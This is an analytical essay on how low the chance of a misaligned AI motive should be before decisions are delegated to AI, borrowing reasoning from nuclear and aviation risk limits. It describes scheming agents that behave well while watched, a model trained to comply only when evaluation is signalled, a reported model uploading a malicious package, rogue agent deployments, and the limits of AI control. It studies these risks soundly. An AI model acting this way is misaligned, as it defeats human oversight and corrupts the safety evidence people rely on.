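# How small the chance of a misaligned motive should be before AI is trusted with consequential decisions

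## What the question asks

The question is how small the chance of a misaligned motive must be before people delegate decisions with serious consequences to an AI system. Delegation means letting the system make or carry out decisions that people will not check, or cannot check competently, before the decisions take effect. Whether that is safe depends partly on why the system behaves well. It may simply aim to follow its instructions, or it may have another aim that good behaviour serves for now. That other aim is a misaligned motive if it would lead the system to act against its instructions once doing so served the aim. Nobody can yet rule out such a motive, and the chance of one that remains after developers have weighed all the available evidence is called the residual probability. Limits that nuclear, aviation and medical regulators have long set on other dangers may suggest an acceptable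 figure, but it is unclear whether those limits carry over to AI or whether anyone can estimate the residual probability well enough to apply one.

Take alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. AI agents already do some of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy, and the best of these methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. Benchmarks fixed in advance settled whether a method worked, so people could check the result. The ambition goes well beyond that. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, hopes for a model "that we trust more than ourselves to do this research well", according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust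 AI to watch over itself?*

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how such a handover might go. Copies of one AI agent work with a team of human researchers to study the next, more capable agent. Together they estimate the probability that the new agent is not scheming, where scheming means hiding a misaligned motive by behaving well while people observe it. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its own successor. The agents do more of the research with each round, until the humans are like a funding body that reads its grant holders' reports.

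If each new agent has a 1 in 100 chance of a misaligned motive, given that all its predecessors were free of one, the chance that at least one agent has such a motive over ten rounds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 per cent. The developer would be accepting that risk of handing its safety research to a system with a reason to corrupt it. Estimates for later agents would then be largely unreliable, because that system would be supplying the evidence. At 1 in a million per agent, the chance over ten rounds is about 1 in 100,000.

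### Motive and behaviour

A spotless record doesn't settle whether an agent has such a motive, although its record is the obvious thing to check. An honest cashier and one who is waiting for someone to leave the safe open may both have ten years of clean accounts.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, applies this to how developers train AI systems. Training rewards some behaviour and so favours whatever inside the system produces it. The same behaviour can come from a system that cares about reward for its own sake, from a schemer, which has some long-term goal of its own and performs well in order to reach deployment, where it can gain more power, or from a patchwork of habits that happened to score well, such as flattering the user. These systems act alike in training, but once deployed, the schemer may disable oversight or steer the training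 of later models, while the patchwork probably lacks the coherence to pursue any new strategy competently.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the point formally. Let θ be a hypothesis about how a system would act in every possible situation, and let P_θ(D) be the probability that a system fitting θ produces the data D in a given finite set of tests. Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are indistinguishable under those tests when P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every D the tests could yield. No rule for interpreting the results can then distinguish them, however differently the two systems would act elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro shows that if a system can respond to signs that it is under test, good results show only that it belongs to the class of systems that behave well under test. To show that such systems can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B,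 that complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation but diverged when the prompt only implied one. The theorem concerns what tests can establish. Neither it nor a model deliberately trained to behave this way gives reason to think that hidden motives are common.

Transcripts of a system's reasoning are useful but limited evidence of its motives. In September 2026, Anthropic published one from a cybersecurity test in which its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The model wrote repeatedly that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that the internet was real, and judged the model's actions consistent with its knowing this. When the company edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions. A system fixed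 on finishing its assigned task could have produced that transcript, but perhaps a system with a worse aim could have too.

Delegation can also fail without a misaligned motive. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes misbehaviour, in which a model pursues goals contrary to its developer's intentions, from failures of ability, such as writing faulty code because a task was too hard. Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly that agents with no hidden aim could still produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments. Reducing the chance of a misaligned motive to zero would not reduce that danger.

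### Risk, and two kinds of threshold

The risk of trusting an AI with a decision depends on how much harm a bad motive could cause, as well as how likely the motive is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the international safety guideline ISO/IEC Guide 51 does the same, while the general management standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities. The narrower definition suits delegation better because it measures risk separately from benefits, which can then be considered when someone decides how much risk to accept.

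A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which extra safety measures become necessary, such as the ability to give usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. It serves as a proxy for a direct limit on risk, because developers can measure what a model can do far more easily than they can estimate the resulting harm. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and for now base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

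Capability thresholds work less well as a substitute when the risk comes from a misaligned motive. Two equally capable systems can have different aims, so a capability threshold can show when such a motive would start to matter, but not whether a system has one. A limit on the residual probability of the motive would address that directly, but it would restrict only one part of the risk. Deriving that limit from a tolerable level of harm requires accounting for the steps between the motive and the harm.

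### From motive to harm

In the simplest version there are three:

P(harm) = P(misaligned motive) × P(it acts on the motive) × P(nobody stops the act)

Each probability assumes that the steps before it have happened, which matters most for the last one. A reviewer who catches 99 per cent of honest mistakes may catch far fewer deliberate ones, and the formula should use the rate for deliberate ones.

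Others break the problem up in much the same way. Delaney and colleagues ask whether a model has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, describes the company factoring each kind of misalignment risk into a product of three terms. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, multiply scores for misaligned motive, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring. Across 13 models, the combined score correlated at 0.84 with the failure rate in 400 simulated scenarios. This is modest support for multiplying, because they built every scenario from the same three factors, and the correlation fell to 0.57 when they compared individual scenarios. Their score is also meant for ranking models and can't be read as a probability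 of harm.

In a hypothetical example, a company will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance that a system causes a particular catastrophe while in service, and it estimates a 1 in 100 chance that the system has a misaligned motive.

| Arrangement | P(it acts on the motive) | P(nobody stops the act) | P(harm) | Largest motive probability within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People review every output | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
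| People review a sample | 0.5 | 0.3 | about 1 in 670 | 1 in 1,500 |
| The AI directs the work | 0.9 | 0.95 | about 1 in 120 | 1 in 8,550 |

The system is the same in every row. Under full review, the company could tolerate a chance of a misaligned motive ten times higher than the system's actual chance. When the AI directs the work, the actual chance is 85 times the limit.

Delegating more decisions to a system with a misaligned motive raises the chance that it will act on that motive, partly because it has more occasions to do so. If the chance were a constant 1 in 1,000 at each decision, the probability of the system acting on the motive at least once would be about 10 per cent over 100 decisions and above 99 per cent over 5,000. Assuming a constant chance is probably too optimistic, because a schemer has reason to wait for a good opportunity, and handing over larger decisions creates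 such opportunities.

Meanwhile, people become less able to stop the act. Reviewers cannot follow all of the work, and Bowkis and colleagues expect the remaining errors to be concentrated where human reviewers are least likely to notice them, because developers train the agents on human approval. Later, the agents may write the safety assessments too. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes full deference as the absence of control, meaning safeguards that hold even against an AI that is trying to defeat them. It also argues that control becomes infeasible anyway once systems are capable enough. Before full deference, people may still do the work in some areas or keep weaker safeguards. As deference becomes complete, both of the later probabilities approach 1, and the probability of harm approaches the probability of the motive.

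Repeated attempts can also make a misbehaving system easier to catch. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* reports Anthropic's argument that a model bent on harm would probably try many times, often where the company monitors, and that staff would detect at least one attempt and respond in time. This argument is reasonable when monitoring is good and people can reverse the harm. It depends on Anthropic's further claim that its models are unlikely to be very capable of secretly undermining oversight, and it is less reassuring when a single act cannot be undone.

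For now, AI systems' limited ability still provides much of the protection against misaligned motives. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to grow substantially within months.

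A developer can use a safety case to argue that the product of the probabilities in the chain is small enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer can argue that any of the probabilities is low. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from lack of ability to stop holding first. In the long run they expect arguments about motive to matter most, since a capable and widely deployed model may have the means and the opportunity.

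### Frequencies and degrees of belief

The limits that other industries publish are mostly limits on how often an event may happen. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, which states its limit per flight-hour, and the British nuclear industry, which states its limits per plant-year. Engineers often have to estimate the actual rate from models and expert judgement because the event is too rare to count, but more operating experience still gives direct evidence of that rate.

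"There is a 1 in 100 chance that this system has a misaligned motive" instead expresses a degree of belief. The system has already been trained and either has the motive or lacks it, so the 1 in 100 measures how much doubt the evidence leaves an informed person. It does not mean that the system will be misaligned for 10,000 of its next million hours of operation.

The same 1 in 100 chance of disloyalty creates a different risk in a group of people than in copies of one AI. An institute with 1,000 human researchers, of whom 1 in 100 are disloyal, has about ten saboteurs and 990 colleagues who might notice them. An institute staffed by 1,000 copies of one AI, with a 1 in 100 probability of a misaligned motive, probably has no saboteurs, but if it has any, it has 1,000. The expected number is ten in both cases, so someone who cares only about that number should be indifferent between the two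 institutes. Someone who relies on colleagues to catch each other should prefer the human one, because if the AI is misaligned, no loyal copies are left to notice the sabotage.

An error in a degree of belief is also much harder to detect. Bowkis and colleagues want the estimate for each new agent to be calibrated, which means that of all the agents given a 1 in 100 chance of scheming, about 1 in 100 should turn out to be schemers. Checking this would take hundreds of agents and some way of learning whether each one is a schemer. Developers have only a handful of comparable systems, and deploying a schemer to find out could cause the catastrophe they are trying to avoid.

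The line between having the motive and lacking it is less sharp than this suggests. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* says that Anthropic's risk report treats misalignment that appears across a wide range of inputs separately from misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For the context-dependent kind, the risk also depends on how often the system meets a context that triggers the motive. In the chain above, that frequency belongs with the probability of acting. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* suggests that motives may also change during deployment, particularly if AI systems acquire lasting memory and keep learning. An estimate made at release would then go out of date.

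Anyone borrowing an industrial limit therefore has to convert it first. If a regulator allows one catastrophe per million years of operation, and the AI will be in service for two years, the total allowance is 2 in a million. With the probabilities from the last row of the table, 0.9 and 0.95, the largest acceptable probability of a misaligned motive is about 1 in 430,000. This limit applies once, to the whole system, when the developer hands over the work.

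## How nuclear regulators set numerical limits

Nuclear power is an obvious place to look for a limit, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell has already applied a nuclear figure to AI. For their first two decades, American regulators had no such figure. A 1954 law required them to ensure "adequate protection" of the public but didn't define the term. Nobody had a method for calculating a reactor's overall risk until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 official history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and a presidential commission told the NRC, which licenses the country's reactors, to explain more clearly how safe a reactor should be. The NRC took seven years to settle on an answer, a period that included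 two workshops and a two-year trial.

### The American safety goals

The August 1986 policy starts from the principle that nuclear plants should bring individuals "no significant additional risk to life and health". Two numerical objectives define "significant". For the average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes.

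The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assumes that accidents kill 5 in 10,000 Americans each year and that cancer kills 2 in 1,000 (White, 2024, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*). The accident figure dates from the 1970s, when road deaths made up about half of it.

- Prompt death: 0.001 × 5 in 10,000 = 5 in 10 million, or 1 in 2 million a year.
- Fatal cancer: 0.001 × 2 in 1,000 = 2 in a million, or 1 in 500,000 a year.

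The 0.1 per cent figure is a judgement by the commissioners, who thought it low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special concern about the risk. They added that a risk above it would not necessarily be significant. Industry commenters had asked for 1 per cent.

Tying the limit to everyday risks has odd effects. White finds that the rate of accidental death had risen to 6.8 in 10,000 by 2022, largely because of drug overdoses. Read literally, the policy would let reactors become more dangerous because more people were dying of overdoses, although White doubts that overdoses belong in the total. Cancer rates also differ between groups, so the 1 in 500,000 figure is about 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk in Mississippi but more than 0.2 per cent of the risk among Asian and Pacific Islander Americans.

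Checking a plant against a limit on deaths is laborious because the result depends on the weather, the evacuation and where people live. NRC staff therefore mostly use two targets for the plant itself. Core damage, in which the fuel overheats and starts to break down, should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. A large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate, should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years. EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, describes the core-damage target as a stand-in for the cancer objective. The release target stands in for the objective on prompt deaths.

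The release target meets its objective if a large early release would give a close neighbour less than a 1 in 20 chance of prompt death (1 in 2 million divided by 1 in 100,000). The core-damage target meets its objective if core damage would give people nearby less than a 1 in 50 chance of fatal cancer (1 in 500,000 divided by 1 in 10,000). White reports that the staff relied on a detailed risk study of one plant, Surry in Virginia, to connect the targets to the objectives. The connection may not hold for reactors of a very different design.

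The core-damage figure is older than this derivation. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards proposed it in 1980. According to the NRC history, the committee paired it with a separate limit on releases because it doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than 1 in 10,000 a year, given earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures. It therefore wanted the containment building to supply the rest of the protection. Under later guidance, containment should fail in no more than one core-damage accident in ten. Core damage corresponds to the first link in the chain from motive to harm, and containment to a later one. The committee set the limit on the first link at about what engineers could demonstrate and relied on the later one for the remaining protection.

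The 1986 statement also proposed a third target, that large releases of any kind should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. This target is still in the policy but has proved hard to use. When NRC staff tried to define "large", they found that any definition would make the target several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to support. The NRC stopped trying to define the term in 1993, and in 2012 it decided that new reactors should switch to the early-release target by the time they first load fuel.

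A plant doesn't have to meet any of these figures to get a licence, because the commissioners decided in 1990 that the calculations were still too uncertain. They use the goals to judge whether their regulations as a whole are strict enough, and a plant that complies with the regulations is presumed safe.

### The British bands

Britain's scheme also came out of a public controversy. After a long inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B power station, the inspector asked the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, to publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. It did so in 1988 and revised the document in 1992.

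The scheme has three bands. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year to a member of the public is intolerable, whatever the benefits. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable, and regulators don't normally press for further reductions. Between these limits, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

The regulator based these figures on risks that people already lived with. At the time, 1 in 10,000 was roughly a person's yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident, and 1 in a million was roughly the risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home. The upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000, about the risk in the more dangerous jobs in industries such as mining. The public limit is ten times stricter, partly because workers choose the job and are paid for it.

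ALARP comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine, and it deliberately favours safety over cost. An operator may refuse a safety measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the gain, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the measure as soon as it cost more than it gained. Suppose 1,000 people near a plant each face a risk of death of 1 in 50,000 a year, and a new pump would halve that risk. Over 40 years the pump would prevent 0.4 deaths on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, an ordinary test would justify spending up to £800,000. If "grossly disproportionate" means five times the benefit, the operator must spend up to £4 million. The law sets no fixed multiple, and much of the argument between operators and regulators is about what it should be.

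Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, note that quantitative thresholds matter less in Britain than in the United States. British operators submit safety cases, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation judges individually. The two systems differ most in practice for plants that already perform well. The NRC has described its goals as the point at which additional regulation is not warranted, whereas a British operator well inside the upper limit must still look for improvements and justify any it rejects.

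### Accidents that kill many people

A limit on each person's risk does not limit how many people a single accident could kill. A plant beside a city and a plant beside a village can expose each neighbour to the same risk, even though an accident at the city plant could kill a thousand times as many people.

Dutch nuclear rules deal with this directly. The yearly probability of an accident that kills at least N people must be below

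F(N) = 0.001 / N²

| Deaths, at least | Permitted probability per year | Probability × deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |

Under the Dutch rule, the last column falls tenfold at each step, so each death counts for more in a larger accident. If regulators cared only about the expected number of deaths, the permitted probability would be inversely proportional to N and the column would be constant. The reason usually given for the extra weight is that a disaster does harm beyond the deaths themselves, such as overwhelming hospitals or emptying a town. The rule counts only people who die soon after the accident, so it omits most victims of radiation, who would die of cancer years later.

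How much extra weight large accidents deserve is disputed. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee suggested a milder weighting, which raised the number of early deaths to the power 1.2, so that 100 deaths in one accident would count as much as about 250 deaths in separate accidents. The NRC did not adopt it. Britain's targets for accidents that eventually kill 100 or more people are an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 a year and an objective of 1 in 10 million a year. The objective matches the Dutch limit, but the upper limit is 100 times looser.

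The squared rule soon produces limits that nobody could verify. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limit is already one in a billion years. For 8 billion deaths it would be roughly 1 in 60 billion trillion a year, which shows only that the rule's designers were thinking about local accidents.

### How a plant shows that it complies

Operators can't wait 10,000 years to see how often a core melts, so they estimate that frequency from failures common enough to measure. White describes three levels of calculation: how often the core is damaged, how much radioactive material then escapes, and how the release affects people outside the plant. The main tool at the first level is the fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

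Here is a hypothetical tree for one route to core damage. A reactor needs electricity for cooling even after it shuts down, and this one has two backup diesel generators. The core suffers damage only if all four of these things happen:

- The grid connection fails, which happens once in 20 years (0.05 a year).
- Diesel A fails (0.02), because it does not start (0.01), stops running (0.008) or is under repair (0.002).
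- Diesel B fails (0.02), for any of the same reasons.
- The crew does not restore power before the batteries run out (0.1).

The analyst adds the probabilities when any one of several causes is enough, which is accurate if they are small, and multiplies them when everything must fail together: 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 2 in a million, or 1 in 500,000 a year. That looks well below a target of 1 in 10,000, even allowing for the other routes to core damage that a full assessment would add.

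Multiplying 0.02 by 0.02 assumes that the diesels fail independently, but the same technician may have serviced both, or both may contain the same bad batch of fuel. If one in 20 diesel failures has a shared cause that disables both, the chance of losing both is 0.05 × 0.02 + (0.95 × 0.02)², or about 0.00136, more than three times the original figure. The crew's 0.1 is even less certain, since it probably comes from simulators and expert judgement.

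| Assumption | Both diesels fail | Crew does not restore power | Core damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures are independent | 0.0004 | 0.1 | 1 in 500,000 |
| One diesel failure in 20 is shared | 0.00136 | 0.1 | 1 in 147,000 |
| As above, with a crew working in chaos | 0.00136 | 0.5 | 1 in 29,000 |

Leaving an event out of the tree can matter more than either correction. Suppose a flood that cuts the grid connection and disables both diesel generators comes once in 1,000 years, and the crew copes half the time. The tree then misses a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year, five times the whole target. Something close to this happened at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, when an earthquake cut the grid connection and the tsunami flooded most of the generators.

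Real assessments have varied widely. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the industry's risk studies, cites two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner, Sequoyah and Watts Bar. An accident was originally calculated to be about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar, but recalculation reduced the difference to a factor of two. The group also reports that a backup shutdown system in General Electric reactors proved much less reliable than predicted. Both examples suggest that a single plant's figure could be off by a factor of several, perhaps ten.

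The research institute staffed by copies of one AI is an extreme case of shared failure. Using one copy to check another for a misaligned motive is like installing a second diesel generator that always breaks down when the first one does. Multiplying the two failure rates would greatly understate the chance that both fail.

The nuclear precedent is least encouraging for deliberate acts, which are even harder to set limits for. The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk, and promised to do everything necessary to keep that risk very low. An AI with a misaligned motive is more like a saboteur than a faulty pump. For future reactors, the NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure*, published in 2007, proposed assuming that an attack happens, calculating the harm that would follow, and setting a limit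 on that harm. AI control researchers similarly assume that a model is trying to defeat its safeguards. This method only works while there are safeguards to test, and none remain under full deference.

### Predictions and the record

Civil power reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, counted from when each reactor first supplied electricity. The number of core-damage accidents in that time depends on what counts as one.

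| What is counted | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Reactors damaged in them (three at Fukushima) | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same, plus partial melts at Fermi 1 (United States), Lucens (Switzerland) and two reactors at Saint-Laurent (France) | 9 | 1 in 2,200 |

The American target is a rate per reactor, which favours the second or third row. The first row is easier to defend statistically, because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. The NRC noted in its 2007 study that analysts had traditionally calculated risk one reactor at a time, even at sites with several, so the usual calculations did not cover accidents involving more than one reactor.

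A rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the target, would have produced two accidents by now on average, and three or more about a third of the time. The record is therefore compatible with the target, but it fits less well with the rates analysts have predicted. The Reactor Safety Study put core melts at about 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, which would produce three or more accidents about 8 per cent of the time. Japanese utilities now report rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million for their reactors. If the rate for the world's reactors had always been 1 in 100,000, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 1 in 900.

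Defenders of the predictions can fairly reply that this pools very different machines. Chernobyl's design could not have been licensed in the United States, and operators everywhere changed their plants after each accident. The American record alone, with one severe accident in about 5,000 reactor-years, is unremarkable at the target rate, but it is too short to confirm anything much better. Even with no accidents, 5,000 reactor-years would rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,700 per reactor-year, at 95 per cent confidence. Excusing each accident afterwards as a special case is also a poor habit, because the next accident will probably have unusual features too.

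### Who chose the numbers

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, present the nuclear limits as a model for how a society should set limits on risk. In their account, the limits came largely from democratic deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts, even during the Cold War. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who thought that technologists in a democracy should measure risk and leave society's representatives to decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now both measure the risk and decide how much is acceptable.

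The NRC's own history supports the reading that the limits also met a political and commercial need. Many of the early proposals came from industry: a trade association, a reactor manufacturer, and Starr, who was by then at EPRI. He suggested an upper bound of 1 death per 10,000 people a year and a design target of 1 in 100 million. Khlaaf and West cite these figures as an example of a nuclear threshold, but the NRC never adopted them. The 1986 policy also gave the industry's stability as one reason for preventing core damage, because accidents erode public confidence in nuclear power. Four years later, the commissioners observed that the plants they had sampled already did better than the health objectives, so the objectives were easy for the industry to accept.

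The regulators also had respectable reasons for setting numerical goals. For decades they had made decisions about acceptable risk without stating a standard, and the advisory committee argued that even a rough one would make those decisions more consistent. The NRC published its drafts for comment and invited public interest groups to its workshops. It could not have calculated how much risk to impose on a plant's neighbours, so some politics was unavoidable, and it was better done in the open. The goals' main weakness is that they cover deaths but not contaminated land. The commissioners declined to add land contamination in 2001, well after Chernobyl had shown how much land an accident could ruin.

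More recent political pressure has mostly been to loosen the rules. In 2024 the commissioners removed a requirement to meet the health objectives from a draft rule for advanced reactors, and let applicants propose their own measure of overall risk instead. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to complete a wholesale revision of its regulations within 18 months. He also told the agency to reconsider the principle of keeping radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, which is closely related to ALARP. The 1986 policy statement was unchanged as of August 2025.

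In November 2025, a British government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton blamed an overly cautious and fragmented regulatory system for much of the cost of nuclear projects. It argued that the way operators and regulators applied ALARP led to great expense for very small reductions in risk. It called for clearer guidance on when a risk is already low enough, and the prime minister, Keir Starmer, accepted its recommendations soon afterwards.

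## Aviation's one-in-a-billion target

Aviation regulators say that a failure that would bring down an airliner should happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. One aircraft flying without a break would need about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours, so the limit is close to the American nuclear target of one large early release in 100,000 reactor-years. Much of the reason it sounds stricter than the nuclear figures is that it is stated in hours instead of years. Aviation's treatment of software is more instructive than the figure itself, because engineers have found no way to show by testing that a program meets it.

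### Where the figure comes from

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, traces the figure to British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current guidance, gives the reasoning:

- Severe accidents from all causes happened about once in a million flight-hours.
- About a tenth of them came from the aircraft's own systems, or one in 10 million hours.
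- A new aircraft should do no worse, so all its system failures together get an allowance of 1 in 10 million per hour.
- An aircraft has about 100 possible system failures that could destroy it. Each gets a hundredth of the allowance, or 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour.

Only the accident rate is close to a measurement. *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, attributes it to "historical evidence". The FAA describes the one-tenth share as a rough estimate. The idea that new aircraft should do no worse than old ones is a judgement about what is reasonable. The hundred failures are an assumption that EASA says regulators made "arbitrarily", and the older European guidance, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, uses the same word.

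Regulators made this guess because engineers couldn't otherwise tell whether an aircraft met the overall limit until they had analysed every system on it numerically. A fixed allowance for each failure let them examine one at a time. But it keeps the total within the limit only if the guess is not too low. An aircraft with 1,000 such failures, each exactly at its allowance, could crash once in a million hours from system failures alone, which was the rate for all causes in the 1960s.

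Airliners now crash far less often than they did then, so the same reasoning would produce a stricter figure today. The FAA has kept the old figure because aircraft designed under it have proved acceptably safe in service. The agency also says the figure isn't a target for the accident rate.

The FAA adopted the British scheme in 1982 and revised it in 1988. The 1988 version kept the limit for catastrophic failures but only implied a category just below them. The 2024 version sets out that category in full. The last column of the table below gives the matching level of rigour for software.

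| Worst effect of the failure | Category | Limit per flight-hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly more work for the crew | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Major | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A |

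The FAA accepts a possible catastrophic failure only if it is not expected to happen in the whole life of an aircraft type. Suppose a type has 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. A failure at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour then has about a 9 per cent chance of happening at least once. If the type had a hundred possible failures, each at the limit, there would be nine crashes on average, so the scheme relies on most failures being much rarer than the limit.

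Besides meeting the number, a design must ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer believes that failure to be. Engineers therefore usually have to consider combinations of failures, whose probabilities they estimate as nuclear analysts do. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault is present 1/1,000 of the time and a second part fails once in a million hours, so the two coincide once in a billion hours. If the manufacturer can't show that failures are independent, the FAA treats them as a single failure, which guards against the mistake in the diesel-generator example. Like the NRC, both aviation agencies leave sabotage out of the calculation.

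### Why software has a level instead of a number

Two valves of the same make usually wear out at different times. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, so a situation that makes one copy fail makes every copy fail.

In its 1988 guidance, the FAA excluded software from its numerical methods, reasoning that nobody could assess how many errors, or what kinds, remained after testing. It now gives a similar explanation, that engineers can test a simple system exhaustively but may be unable even to list all the states of a complex one. The FAA instead accepts "development assurance", which is evidence that the developers worked in a way likely to find and correct their mistakes. The worse the effects of a failure, the more rigour it expects.

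The usual standard for software is DO-178C, which has 26 objectives for Level D, 62 for Level C, 69 for Level B and 71 for Level A. They include tracing each piece of code to a requirement and checking that the tests exercise all the code. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, and people other than the developers must check more of the work.

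The standard expressly states that a software level doesn't imply a failure rate and that safety analysts may not use it as one. Level A software therefore can't be assumed to fail less than once in a billion hours. The step from Level B to Level A accompanies a hundredfold cut in the permitted failure rate, but nobody has shown that the two objectives and some independent checking it adds make failures a hundred times rarer.

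The limited evidence available points the other way. In 2003, Andy German of the British defence company QinetiQ reported on an analysis of already certified software for military aircraft. The analysts found errors, a small share of them relevant to safety, and no discernible difference between Level A and Level B code. Error counts don't directly measure failures, since some errors almost never matter, but a large difference in reliability should have had some visible effect on the errors found.

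The service record is more encouraging. In October 2008 the flight-control computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 mishandled bad data from a sensor and twice pitched the aircraft down, seriously injuring 12 people. Australian investigators found that this was the only such event in 28 million flight-hours on the A330 and its sister type, the A340. That rate is within the limit for a hazardous failure, but a single event is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 5 million to 1 in 1.1 billion per flight-hour.

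The Qantas computers ran the algorithm their designers had specified, but the algorithm was wrong. A high assurance level is decent evidence that a program meets its specification, but much weaker evidence that the specification is right. Nobody has a sound way to convert the level into a failure rate.

### What failure-free testing can show

The obvious alternative is to run the software for a long time and count the failures. Suppose it has the same probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent:

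(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If p were any higher, the tests would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. The same rule gave the figure of 1 in 1,700 for 5,000 reactor-years without an accident.

| Testing without a failure | Hours | Upper bound on failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One computer for a year | 8,766 | 1 in 2,900 |
| 100 computers for a year | 877,000 | 1 in 290,000 |
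| 1,000 computers for ten years | 88 million | 1 in 29 million |
| One computer for about 340,000 years | 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

A single failure during testing would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. These totals hold only if nobody changes the software in the meantime and the tests resemble real service, which is doubtful for any system that can recognise a test.

Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, considered two ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One is to watch failures become rarer as programmers fix the faults, and to extrapolate the trend. They found that these "reliability growth" models still need far too much testing, because the data never come near such low failure rates.

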